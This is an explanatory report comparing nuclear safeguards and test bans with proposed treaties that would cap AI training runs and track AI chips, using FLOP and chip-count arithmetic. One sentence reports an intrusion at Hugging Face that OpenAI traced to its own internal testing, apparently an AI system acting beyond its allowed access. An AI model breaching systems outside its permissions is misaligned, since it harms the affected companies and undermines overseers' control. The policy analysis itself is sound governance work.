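# Nuclear material accounting and nuclear test bans as models for limits on AI computing

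## The two nuclear models and the AI proposals that use them

Two parts of nuclear arms control have become models for people who want to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In nuclear material accounting, inspectors keep track of the uranium and plutonium that could go into a bomb. Under test bans, states agree not to carry out test explosions, and a worldwide network of sensors picks up signs of violations. Some proposed AI agreements combine the two. Governments would count and locate the specialised chips used to build AI models, which is a stock limit, and would cap the size of the computing jobs that produce new models, which is an activity limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text of one such agreement and present existing treaties as precedents. They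 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people.

### What a bomb needs and what a test proves

A nuclear explosion comes from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 or plutonium-239 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If on average more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction grows, and in a weapon it doubles dozens of times in about a millionth of a second. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A bomb therefore needs a minimum amount of fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain this chain reaction. Depending on the design, the minimum is a few kilograms of plutonium or some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

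That material is hard to get. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so weapon programmes use enrichment plants, usually long halls of centrifuges, to raise the share to around 90 percent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors create it from the common form of uranium, and a chemical plant then separates it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. Either route takes years, large buildings and unusual equipment. The basic physics has been public for decades, so a state that wants a bomb but lacks one is usually short of material. Governments mostly inspect this industry instead of banning it because enrichment plants also make fuel for power stations and reactors generate electricity.

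A test explosion shows whether a particular weapon design works. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, because its engineers trusted the simple method of firing one piece of uranium into another. They did not trust the plutonium design, in which precisely timed explosives had to squeeze a sphere evenly from all sides, so they tested it in New Mexico in July 1945 before using it at Nagasaki. A test also measures the yield (the energy released, in kilotons of TNT equivalent) and shows designers where their calculations were wrong. Compact warheads and hydrogen bombs leave much less room for error than the Hiroshima bomb did. A test ban therefore makes advanced weapons hard to develop and rely on, but does little to stop a state with enough nuclear material from building a crude one.

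### The agency and the treaties

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, consist of declarations by states, measurements, and inspections. Much of this work follows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and agree to negotiate disarmament.

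According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), all but ten states are bound by some treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The ten are the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and five others that have joined no nonproliferation treaty. Every other state must report how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly check the reports on site. To find secret facilities, the inspectors depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the spies and satellites that the IAEA lacks.

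Three treaties restrict testing:

- The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground.
- The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 prohibits the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) from testing weapons underground above 150 kilotons.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force.

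The International Monitoring System, the sensor network built to verify the 1996 treaty, operates nonetheless. Its stations, some 300 by Baker's count, detect the waves and airborne particles that a nuclear explosion releases.

### Chips, FLOP and training runs

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets the weights automatically. A program repeatedly runs vast amounts of text or other data through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question, and does not change the weights.

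Training and running an AI model both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting these floating-point operations, or FLOP. An AI chip is a processor that can do enormous numbers of them at once. NVIDIA's H100, a common AI chip, has become a standard unit of comparison, so the capacity of a mixed collection of chips can be stated in H100-equivalents.

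A rough calculation shows why training large models takes thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real run might achieve half of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 250 years. Two thousand chips would need about a month and a half, provided that fast cables connect them, because they must keep exchanging results. The leading companies' biggest runs are far larger. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so two thousand would cost more than $60 million, excluding the building and power.

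AI chips resemble fissile material in some ways. They are costly and specialised, and an ambitious project needs a lot of them. Baker sees further similarities in verification, since inspectors in both cases would have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, and track a whole country's holdings of something with peaceful uses. But the same chips that train a dangerous model also run harmless ones and do scientific work every day, while highly enriched uranium has far fewer civilian uses.

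The analogy between a training run and a nuclear test is looser. A test checks a weapon that already exists, whereas a training run makes the model, so a cap on training serves some of the same purpose as limits on fissile material. Stations in other countries can detect the shock from an underground explosion, but a training run happens inside a data center whose chips could equally be answering customers' questions.

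### Checks inside a state and checks between states

*Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, who both have a background in nuclear weapons policy, divides the nuclear record into two systems. People who borrow from that record often treat it as one. The essay describes the IAEA's task as verification inside a state. Inspectors determine whether a civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, and above all they try to detect in good time if a government diverts enough material for a weapon. A government that refuses safeguards is in breach for that reason alone.

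In arms control verification, states observe one another and judge whether what they see fits the restrictions they negotiated. The methods vary. Inspections were extremely intrusive under the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, while the International Monitoring System works entirely from a distance. Panda and McKeon remark that AI writers "appear to flow freely between both" nuclear models, though these writers usually draw on the IAEA when discussing computing inside a country.

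The IAEA mostly inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons, and it answers to an international membership. The NPT never required the five nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to it. When Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals, each checked the other's compliance for itself. To matter, an AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China, which lead the field. Simply copying the IAEA would mean asking both to accept outside inspections that the strongest parties to the NPT never accepted for their weapons programmes.

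The MIRI draft contains both kinds of checking. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and be the first members of its governing Executive Council. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the two powers alone probably a couple of years. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents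 outside monitored facilities. It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or could defeat the verification. Export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of a forbidden project would back up these rules.

The draft takes its monitored facilities and its inspectors with physical access to chips from the IAEA model. Its provisions for the United States and China to gather their own information and reach their own judgments about each other come from arms control. The draft needs both because an inspector in a declared data centre learns nothing about an undeclared one, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a model or running one.

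Panda and McKeon grant that the available technology has limited what nuclear verification could do, but they think domestic and international politics have been the main obstacle throughout its history, and they expect the same for AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement did not exist when they wrote. People disagree about whether the comparison with nuclear weapons helps at all, and Panda and McKeon doubt parts of it.

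### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026 no treaty limits AI chips or the size of training runs, but pressure for some kind of limit has grown inside AI companies. In July 2026 employees of these companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that had 1,171 signatures in an early count. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. They say that society may need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

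They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and the statement does not mention chips, FLOP or inspectors. Fortune (2026) connected the alarm behind the statement to an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own internal testing days after Hugging Face had contained it. Fortune also reported that some experts suggest a deal similar to nuclear arms control. The request is close to what Baker had recommended three years earlier, which was to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and to build a limited verification system that governments could extend quickly if they ever wanted to.

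Governments have so far produced talks, principles and voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies (Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for strong internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it morally binding, but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. Outside audits check a company's conduct in its own country, but they give Beijing no evidence about American training runs.

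The main step between the United States and China came a few days earlier, when they agreed after a three-day summit in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The summit produced no major breakthroughs. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

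Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. This is a kind of activity limit, but it would be very hard to check from outside, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. The two countries are also still far from counting chips together. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it may still buy while it builds its own. If that continues, American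 sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Britain has made the strongest statement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

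Researchers still do most of the work on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors that appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort possible methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. They consider some methods more mature than others, and they expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and contact with the authorities and companies concerned.

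## Choosing what to limit: the stock, its production or the activity

A government that wants to restrict a dangerous technology can limit how much of it people hold, how much factories add each year, or how people use it. Nuclear negotiators have tried all three, usually in separate agreements, and every kind of limit left a gap. People proposing limits on AI face the same choice, with chips in place of uranium and plutonium and training runs in place of test explosions.

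### What each nuclear limit leaves open

Safeguards limit stocks, but they rarely set a maximum. A state without nuclear weapons may own as much enriched uranium or plutonium as it likes, as long as all of it stays under safeguards. Japan legally owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs. The weakness is that a government can change its mind and keep the material. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

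A limit on production would stop the stock from growing. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty, known as the fissile material cut-off treaty, to ban production of fissile material for weapons. Two years later the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, agreed on a mandate for negotiations, but the talks have never got past a few weeks of meetings in 1998. The main dispute is over material that already exists. Most nuclear powers want the treaty to cover only future production. Pakistan, which fears that India has more material in reserve, objects that this would make its disadvantage permanent, and one objection is enough to block negotiations.

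The United States, Russia, Britain and France have all announced that they no longer make fissile material for weapons. They can stop because they already have large stocks. The world has more than a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium, nearly all of it in nuclear-armed states, and a ban on new production would not reduce this stock.

Test bans limit an activity, not the number of weapons a state holds. South Africa built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s without fully testing any of them, using the same simple method as the Hiroshima bomb, so a test ban would not have stopped it. A state that already has weapons can stop testing and still keep or expand its arsenal. The United States ended its explosive tests in 1992 and kept thousands of warheads in service over the following decades with the help of inspections, computer simulations and experiments too small to set off a chain reaction.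 China declared a halt to its tests in 1996 and, by most outside estimates, has more than doubled its arsenal since.

Negotiators have also exempted the parts of an activity that they could not check. The 1963 treaty permits underground tests, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, attributes this exemption to the difficulty of verification. Seismologists at the time could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections would have settled doubtful cases but also created openings for spies, and Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many to allow each year. They therefore banned only the tests they could detect from a distance.

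### The same three limits for chips

A production limit would reduce the stock of AI chips much sooner than the stock of nuclear material. Uranium-235 takes 700 million years to lose half its atoms, and plutonium-239 takes 24,000, so decay would barely reduce existing stocks over any realistic planning period. AI chips typically last only a few years, as Scher and colleagues note, so the world's stock would shrink within a decade if factories stopped making them. Chip production is also easier to supervise than most industries. NVIDIA designs the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that those factories need. China is developing its own supply chain, but it is still an exception.

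Even so, the MIRI draft does not cap the number of AI chips in the world. Article V, which contains the rule on clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, lets a country have as many chips as it can declare and keep in monitored facilities, much as Japan can have its plutonium. Article VI requires monitoring of new chips from the factory until they are installed at a declared site, and chip production must stop where monitoring is not feasible.

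Only paragraph 7 of Article VI provides for a cap on output, and the cap is optional. The Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production", set so that owners can replace old chips and expand modestly but cannot accumulate enough to develop superintelligence quickly. The Council takes such decisions by consensus, so either the United States or China could prevent a cap. China would have a reason to do so, because American companies have many more AI chips than Chinese ones and a rule that allowed only replacement and modest growth would preserve the gap. Pakistan, which has the same power to block the cut-off treaty, makes a similar complaint about it.

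The draft presumes approval for chip sales between members, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of the whole Council because a factory can produce chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up its own chip industry under the agreement's protection and then withdraws, as North Korea withdrew from the NPT.

### How the published proposals choose

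The simplest of the other proposals is Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its main provision is a ban on developing AI systems using more than a set amount of computation, which is a pure activity limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also proposes a treaty with a computing threshold, but crossing it would trigger oversight instead of a ban. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores how control over computing could help to run several institutions that people have suggested on the nuclear model.

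*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and build stable international institutions in the meantime. Its licensing thresholds appear in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments. In Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues for hard worldwide caps (*How to not build AGI*) and gives a worked example (*Appendixes*). Daley imagines a narrower case, in which the United States and China keep competing but agree to warn each other about large training runs.

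The newest detailed scheme is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in mid-2026. The group's earlier outline, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, describes Plan A as a deal between the United States and China to slow the final approach to superintelligence, with chip tracking and an international registry so that each side can check the other. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay defending the plan, lists the chip rules.

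| Proposal | Chip rule | Training rule | Verification | Nuclear precedent named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Declare and monitor clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; optional cap on yearly production | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP; ban on further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP | Inspectors on site, cameras, power and network measurements, reruns of declared work, national intelligence | NPT, IAEA safeguards, Threshold Test Ban Treaty, INF Treaty, START I |
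| ControlAI | Licence for data centres and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP; ban on superintelligence and certain capabilities at any size | National regulator, hardware tracking, identity checks on customers | None |
| Keep the Future Human (Aguirre) | Regular remote permission for fast-linked clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP; reports above 10²⁵ FLOP; limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model | Security features in the chips, with reports to national and international agencies | IAEA; comparison with enriched uranium |
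| Daley | Inventories of covered chips | Declaration in advance and monitoring above a threshold he leaves open; no ceiling | Tamper-evident records, compared with the inventories; access on request when evidence looks wrong | 1963 test-ban negotiations |
| Astral Codex Ten (on Plan A) | Register and inspect chip factories, buyers and data centres | Shared ceiling that rises over time; public reports of run sizes | Proof of which code is running; eventually, software that lets either country halt the chips | None; comparison with controlled medicines |

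All five pair some knowledge of where AI chips are with some rule about training, but none fixes a maximum number of chips. They differ in how strict the training rule should be. The MIRI draft and Aguirre's caps would forbid the largest runs, and ControlAI would license them. Daley would let both countries train models of any size as long as the other side knew in advance, which he calls a weaker bargain than a cap but still a useful one. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1988, when each agreed to announce launches of its long-range ballistic missiles at least a day ahead. The agreement made a test launch less likely to look like an attack, though it didn't limit the missiles themselves.

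Daley's version depends on both countries preferring to avoid surprise. He concedes that a country expecting a small lead to become permanent would gain nothing by giving warning. Other strategists would set no agreed limit on the great powers. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists, as governments do with fissile material, and rely on each great power's threat to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence.

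Plan A also contains a production limit, for consumer chips rather than AI chips. It estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. No government could do that in secret today, but it would become easier if the output of consumer devices grew greatly. If output were on course to roughly double, Plan A suggests redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI, or capping sales of ordinary ones and letting manufacturers trade permits.

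Some rules on chip stocks already exist without a treaty. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, certify the physical security of their customers' customers and send chips to an outside laboratory for performance checks. The rules came with a policy of selling certain chips to China. Like the White House accord, they give Beijing no evidence of what American companies hold.

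### Why a chip rule and a training rule need each other

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats the tracking of hardware as insufficient unless somebody also controls how owners use it. A little arithmetic shows why, and why the dependence runs in the other direction too. The time that a cluster needs for a training run is

time = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip).

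Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins in the MIRI draft, and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Anyone who stays small enough to avoid inspection would therefore need two years for a single forbidden run. Similarly, a data centre just below ControlAI's licensing line, or about 100 H100s, would need three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster just below Aguirre's line for remote permission, about 1,000 H100s, would need more than 30 years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only four months to reach the size he wants owners to report.

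These figures assume that nobody can join many small clusters into one large one over the internet. So far that has been hard. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest decentralised training run at about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. The MIRI draft also restricts research on training methods that would make joining clusters easier.

Suppose an agreement had only the chip rule, and nobody checked what the chips were doing. The largest data centres have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one of them could in theory do 10²⁴ operations in about three hours. To prevent forbidden runs by limiting chip numbers alone, the agreement would have to keep every owner down to a handful of chips, which amounts to banning AI data centres. The world would lose the assistants, medical tools and scientific software that run on the same hardware, because chips have no civilian grade as uranium does.

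A training cap without a chip rule would be hard to verify. Unlike a nuclear test, a training run produces no shock wave that other countries can detect, so foreign governments would have to take a company's word for the size of a run unless they knew where the chips were and could see the records. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. A cap without checks would still have some effect, especially in countries where employees can report violations and courts can punish them. But it would do little to reassure a rival government, and the MIRI draft depends on that reassurance.

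*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose checking devices in data centres and build a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to analyse the results without exposing secrets. The scheme requires the parties to know which data centres to equip.

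The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest nuclear example of this kind of combination. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, to run only about 5,000 centrifuges, and to avoid certain weapons-related work, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions. The negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from a few months. No single limit would have secured that year, because Iran could have refilled a small stock in weeks if it had enough centrifuges, or drawn on a large stock if only its centrifuges were limited. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By the middle of 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapon grade.

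*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, raises a related danger. Plan A would have the United States and China pause software progress while they build up enormous amounts of computing power, partly to help make AI safer. Forethought compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood, because if the deal collapsed, all those chips would be available for a much faster race. The objection applies to any agreement that limits training but lets chips accumulate, including the MIRI draft if the Executive Council never uses its power to cap production. At the rate used above, a single data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling, in about four months. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce superintelligence, but four months is little time for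 other governments to notice, agree on a response and act.

### Destroying the chips or counting only the new ones

Destruction would lengthen that time more than any other measure, and past treaties have required it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships its members had to scrap, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their stocks. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. New chip factories are also hard to hide.

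Scher and colleagues reject the idea because they think inspectors can track chips and check their use, so a longer warning time is not clearly worth losing every useful service the chips provide. Keeping the chips also gives countries a reason to join, because members may run theirs under supervision while outsiders cannot buy any. The NPT offers a similar exchange, with access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. Scher and colleagues admit that their compromise may not strike the best balance between cost and safety.

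Article VII of their draft offers an intermediate option. If inspectors cannot tell whether a group of chips is doing forbidden work, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors then confirm that they stay off. The IAEA did something similar in North Korea in 2007, when it sealed the Yongbyon nuclear complex and monitored the shutdown. Two years later North Korea expelled the inspectors and resumed the work. Switching chips off preserves their value, but their owner could likewise expel the inspectors and switch them back on.

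The case against destroying chips depends on verification, and one reason to think verification is feasible has weakened. Scher and colleagues wrote that monitoring was easier because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running, so inspectors could concentrate on training. *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the companies themselves expect AI research to be automated, which puts that in doubt. If finished models can do that research, inspectors will also have to check what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder. They warn that verification could become impossible if governments wait too long. Destroying chips would also require inspectors, because somebody would have to find the chips first. The draft treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials have certified their destruction,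 so an owner cannot hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

Counting only new chips would be much easier, because factories are easier to watch than thousands of existing sites. Production is also growing so fast that chips made after an agreement would soon outnumber the old ones. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Two thousand hidden H100s would be 0.02 percent of a world stock of ten million, but could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

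A voluntary register of old chips would not solve this, because some owners would refuse to take part and the US and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of leaving chips off it. Remote monitoring would not solve it yet either, because it is at an early stage and an owner whose chips nobody has located could decline to install the software update that turns it on.

Aguirre is more hopeful on this last point, arguing in *Keep the Future Human* that chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them, and that current AI chips already have the features needed for a first version. With the help of a few large companies, an authority could then license computing in small amounts and cut off an owner who broke the rules, without seeing anyone's data or models. Scher and colleagues think a determined owner could probably defeat the security of today's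 chips, so they want inspectors on site until better hardware exists. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that inspired the MIRI draft, accepts that remote checks could be enough for new chips designed for the purpose.

Aguirre's approach should get easier with time, because today's chips will wear out and secure ones could replace them. The old chips matter most in the first few years, when the parties also have the least reason to trust one another. *The Scramble* sets out a plan in which governments would make an interim deal without waiting for better hardware. The deal would set strict requirements for data centres above a certain size and rely on whatever crude and intrusive checks the governments could agree on. It would be meant to gain about three months, which they would use to build the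 tools for a lasting agreement.

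## Choosing the unit of account

To limit a stock, the parties to an agreement have to decide what to count and how much they can tolerate missing. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms of uranium and plutonium, and they plan their work around the amount that might be enough for one bomb. The MIRI draft counts chips by computing speed. It doesn't specify a comparable amount, but its numbers imply one.

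### How much material might make a bomb

Nuclear inspectors work with a figure called the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For uranium the agency counts only the uranium-235, and the figure is 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium (less than 20 percent). Inspectors aim to be able to conclude, after each accounting period at a plant, that nobody removed a significant quantity or more.

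The significant quantities include the material a state would lose in making the metal and shaping the parts. They differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that sustain a chain reaction, which vary with the material's shape, its density and the metal around it. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so 8 kilograms would cover that design plus some waste. The Hiroshima bomb used a simple method that uses material inefficiently, and it contained about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities.

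Critics have long argued that the figures are too high. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that even a country with little expertise could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 3 kilograms. A bomb of that size would destroy a city centre. Cochran and Paine wanted the IAEA to cut its figures roughly eightfold. If they are right, a state could take enough plutonium for two small bombs without reaching the loss that inspectors plan to detect.

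The IAEA has kept its figures since the 1970s. The main defence is that they describe a country building its first bomb, which would probably choose a cautious design and waste material while learning to work with it. This argument is weaker for a state that obtains a proven design, as Libya did when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network supplied it with drawings of a Chinese bomb. Another argument is that lower figures would be expensive, because inspectors would have to visit more often and measure more precisely, and plants that process tonnes of plutonium already have trouble accounting for it to within 8 kilograms.

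### Why the grade of uranium is a barrier

The IAEA also sorts material by how much work remains before it could go into a bomb. Direct-use material needs no further enrichment or time in a reactor. It includes highly enriched uranium and nearly all plutonium, even the plutonium in spent reactor fuel. Everything else is indirect-use material.

| Material | Category | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
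|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Direct use | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds; 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | Direct use | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds; 1–3 months from irradiated fuel |
| Low-enriched uranium | Indirect use | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Natural uranium | Indirect use | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |

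These times assume that the state has already built and tested the plants it needs and has finished all the other parts of the bomb.

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, which cannot explode in any practical device. A state that wanted a bomb would have to enrich this fuel further in centrifuges, which leave some of the uranium-235 behind. The figure for low-enriched uranium is therefore three times higher. About 1,900 kilograms of 4 percent fuel contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If a state extracted 25 kilograms of it for a bomb, the other 50 would remain in uranium enriched to about 2.7 percent.

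Enriching natural uranium to 4 percent takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90 percent, because most of the unwanted atoms have to be removed to get that far. By mid-2025 Iran had 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which was closer still to weapons grade and contained nearly ten significant quantities. The 20 percent line is also partly a convention. In 2024 Scott Kemp, Richard Garwin and colleagues argued in *Science* that a tonne or less of uranium just below the line could make a practical bomb.

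Even an imperfect barrier helps inspectors concentrate on the material nearest to a weapon. For some purposes the IAEA measures material in effective kilograms, a unit that takes grade into account. Plutonium counts at its weight in kilograms, and enriched uranium at its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne of 4 percent reactor fuel is 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne of 90 percent uranium is 810.

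### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

The MIRI draft measures chips by their speed, since they have no enrichment level. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Many chips also work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but roughly twice as fast to process. The draft therefore allows a second measure, speed multiplied by the number of bits, which is about the same for an H100 in either format.

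Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses a slightly different method, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. By this method, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the choice of number format rarely matters, but the unit is an imperfect proxy because a chip's actual performance can differ from its specifications.

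The rule on covered chip clusters partly makes up for this weakness. A set of AI chips is a covered cluster if it has more computing speed or more memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits per second, so the rule doesn't count the computers of unconnected households as one set. Three standard servers in one building, with eight H100s each, are a covered cluster.

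The memory clause is meant to stop people from splitting a forbidden training run among many small sites, each of which would need enough memory for its share of the work. It also covers chips that are slow but have a lot of memory. NVIDIA designed one such chip, the H20, to comply with American limits on exports to China. It has about 15 percent of the H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. If the rule counted only speed, an owner could keep more than 100 H20s without declaring them, but under the memory clause 14 are enough to make a covered cluster.

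Scher and colleagues chose 16 as a compromise, aiming for a threshold high enough to leave hobbyists alone and low enough that undeclared chips would be too slow for a large training run. A lower threshold would cover more chips, but small clusters are hard to find, and the group already expects 16 to be difficult to enforce. They call their numbers best guesses and say the threshold might have to drop to 8. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could change the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

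The draft also counts any chips that could train or run AI models if together they exceed the threshold. It does not rely on a definition of an AI chip, because there is no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced processors.

### How many chips make a forbidden run

Scher and colleagues assume that chips work in 8-bit arithmetic and achieve half of their peak speed, which for an H100 is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The same assumptions show how many chips a state would need to finish a forbidden run in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

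10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 130 chips.

This is the closest thing to a significant quantity of chips, and at 2025 prices it would cost about $4 million. The draft's threshold of 16 is about one eighth of this quantity. By coincidence, the IAEA sets a similar threshold for plutonium, counting a site as a full nuclear facility if it regularly uses more than one effective kilogram, an eighth of a significant quantity. Smaller nuclear sites must still report what they have, but the MIRI draft includes no register of smaller groups of chips.

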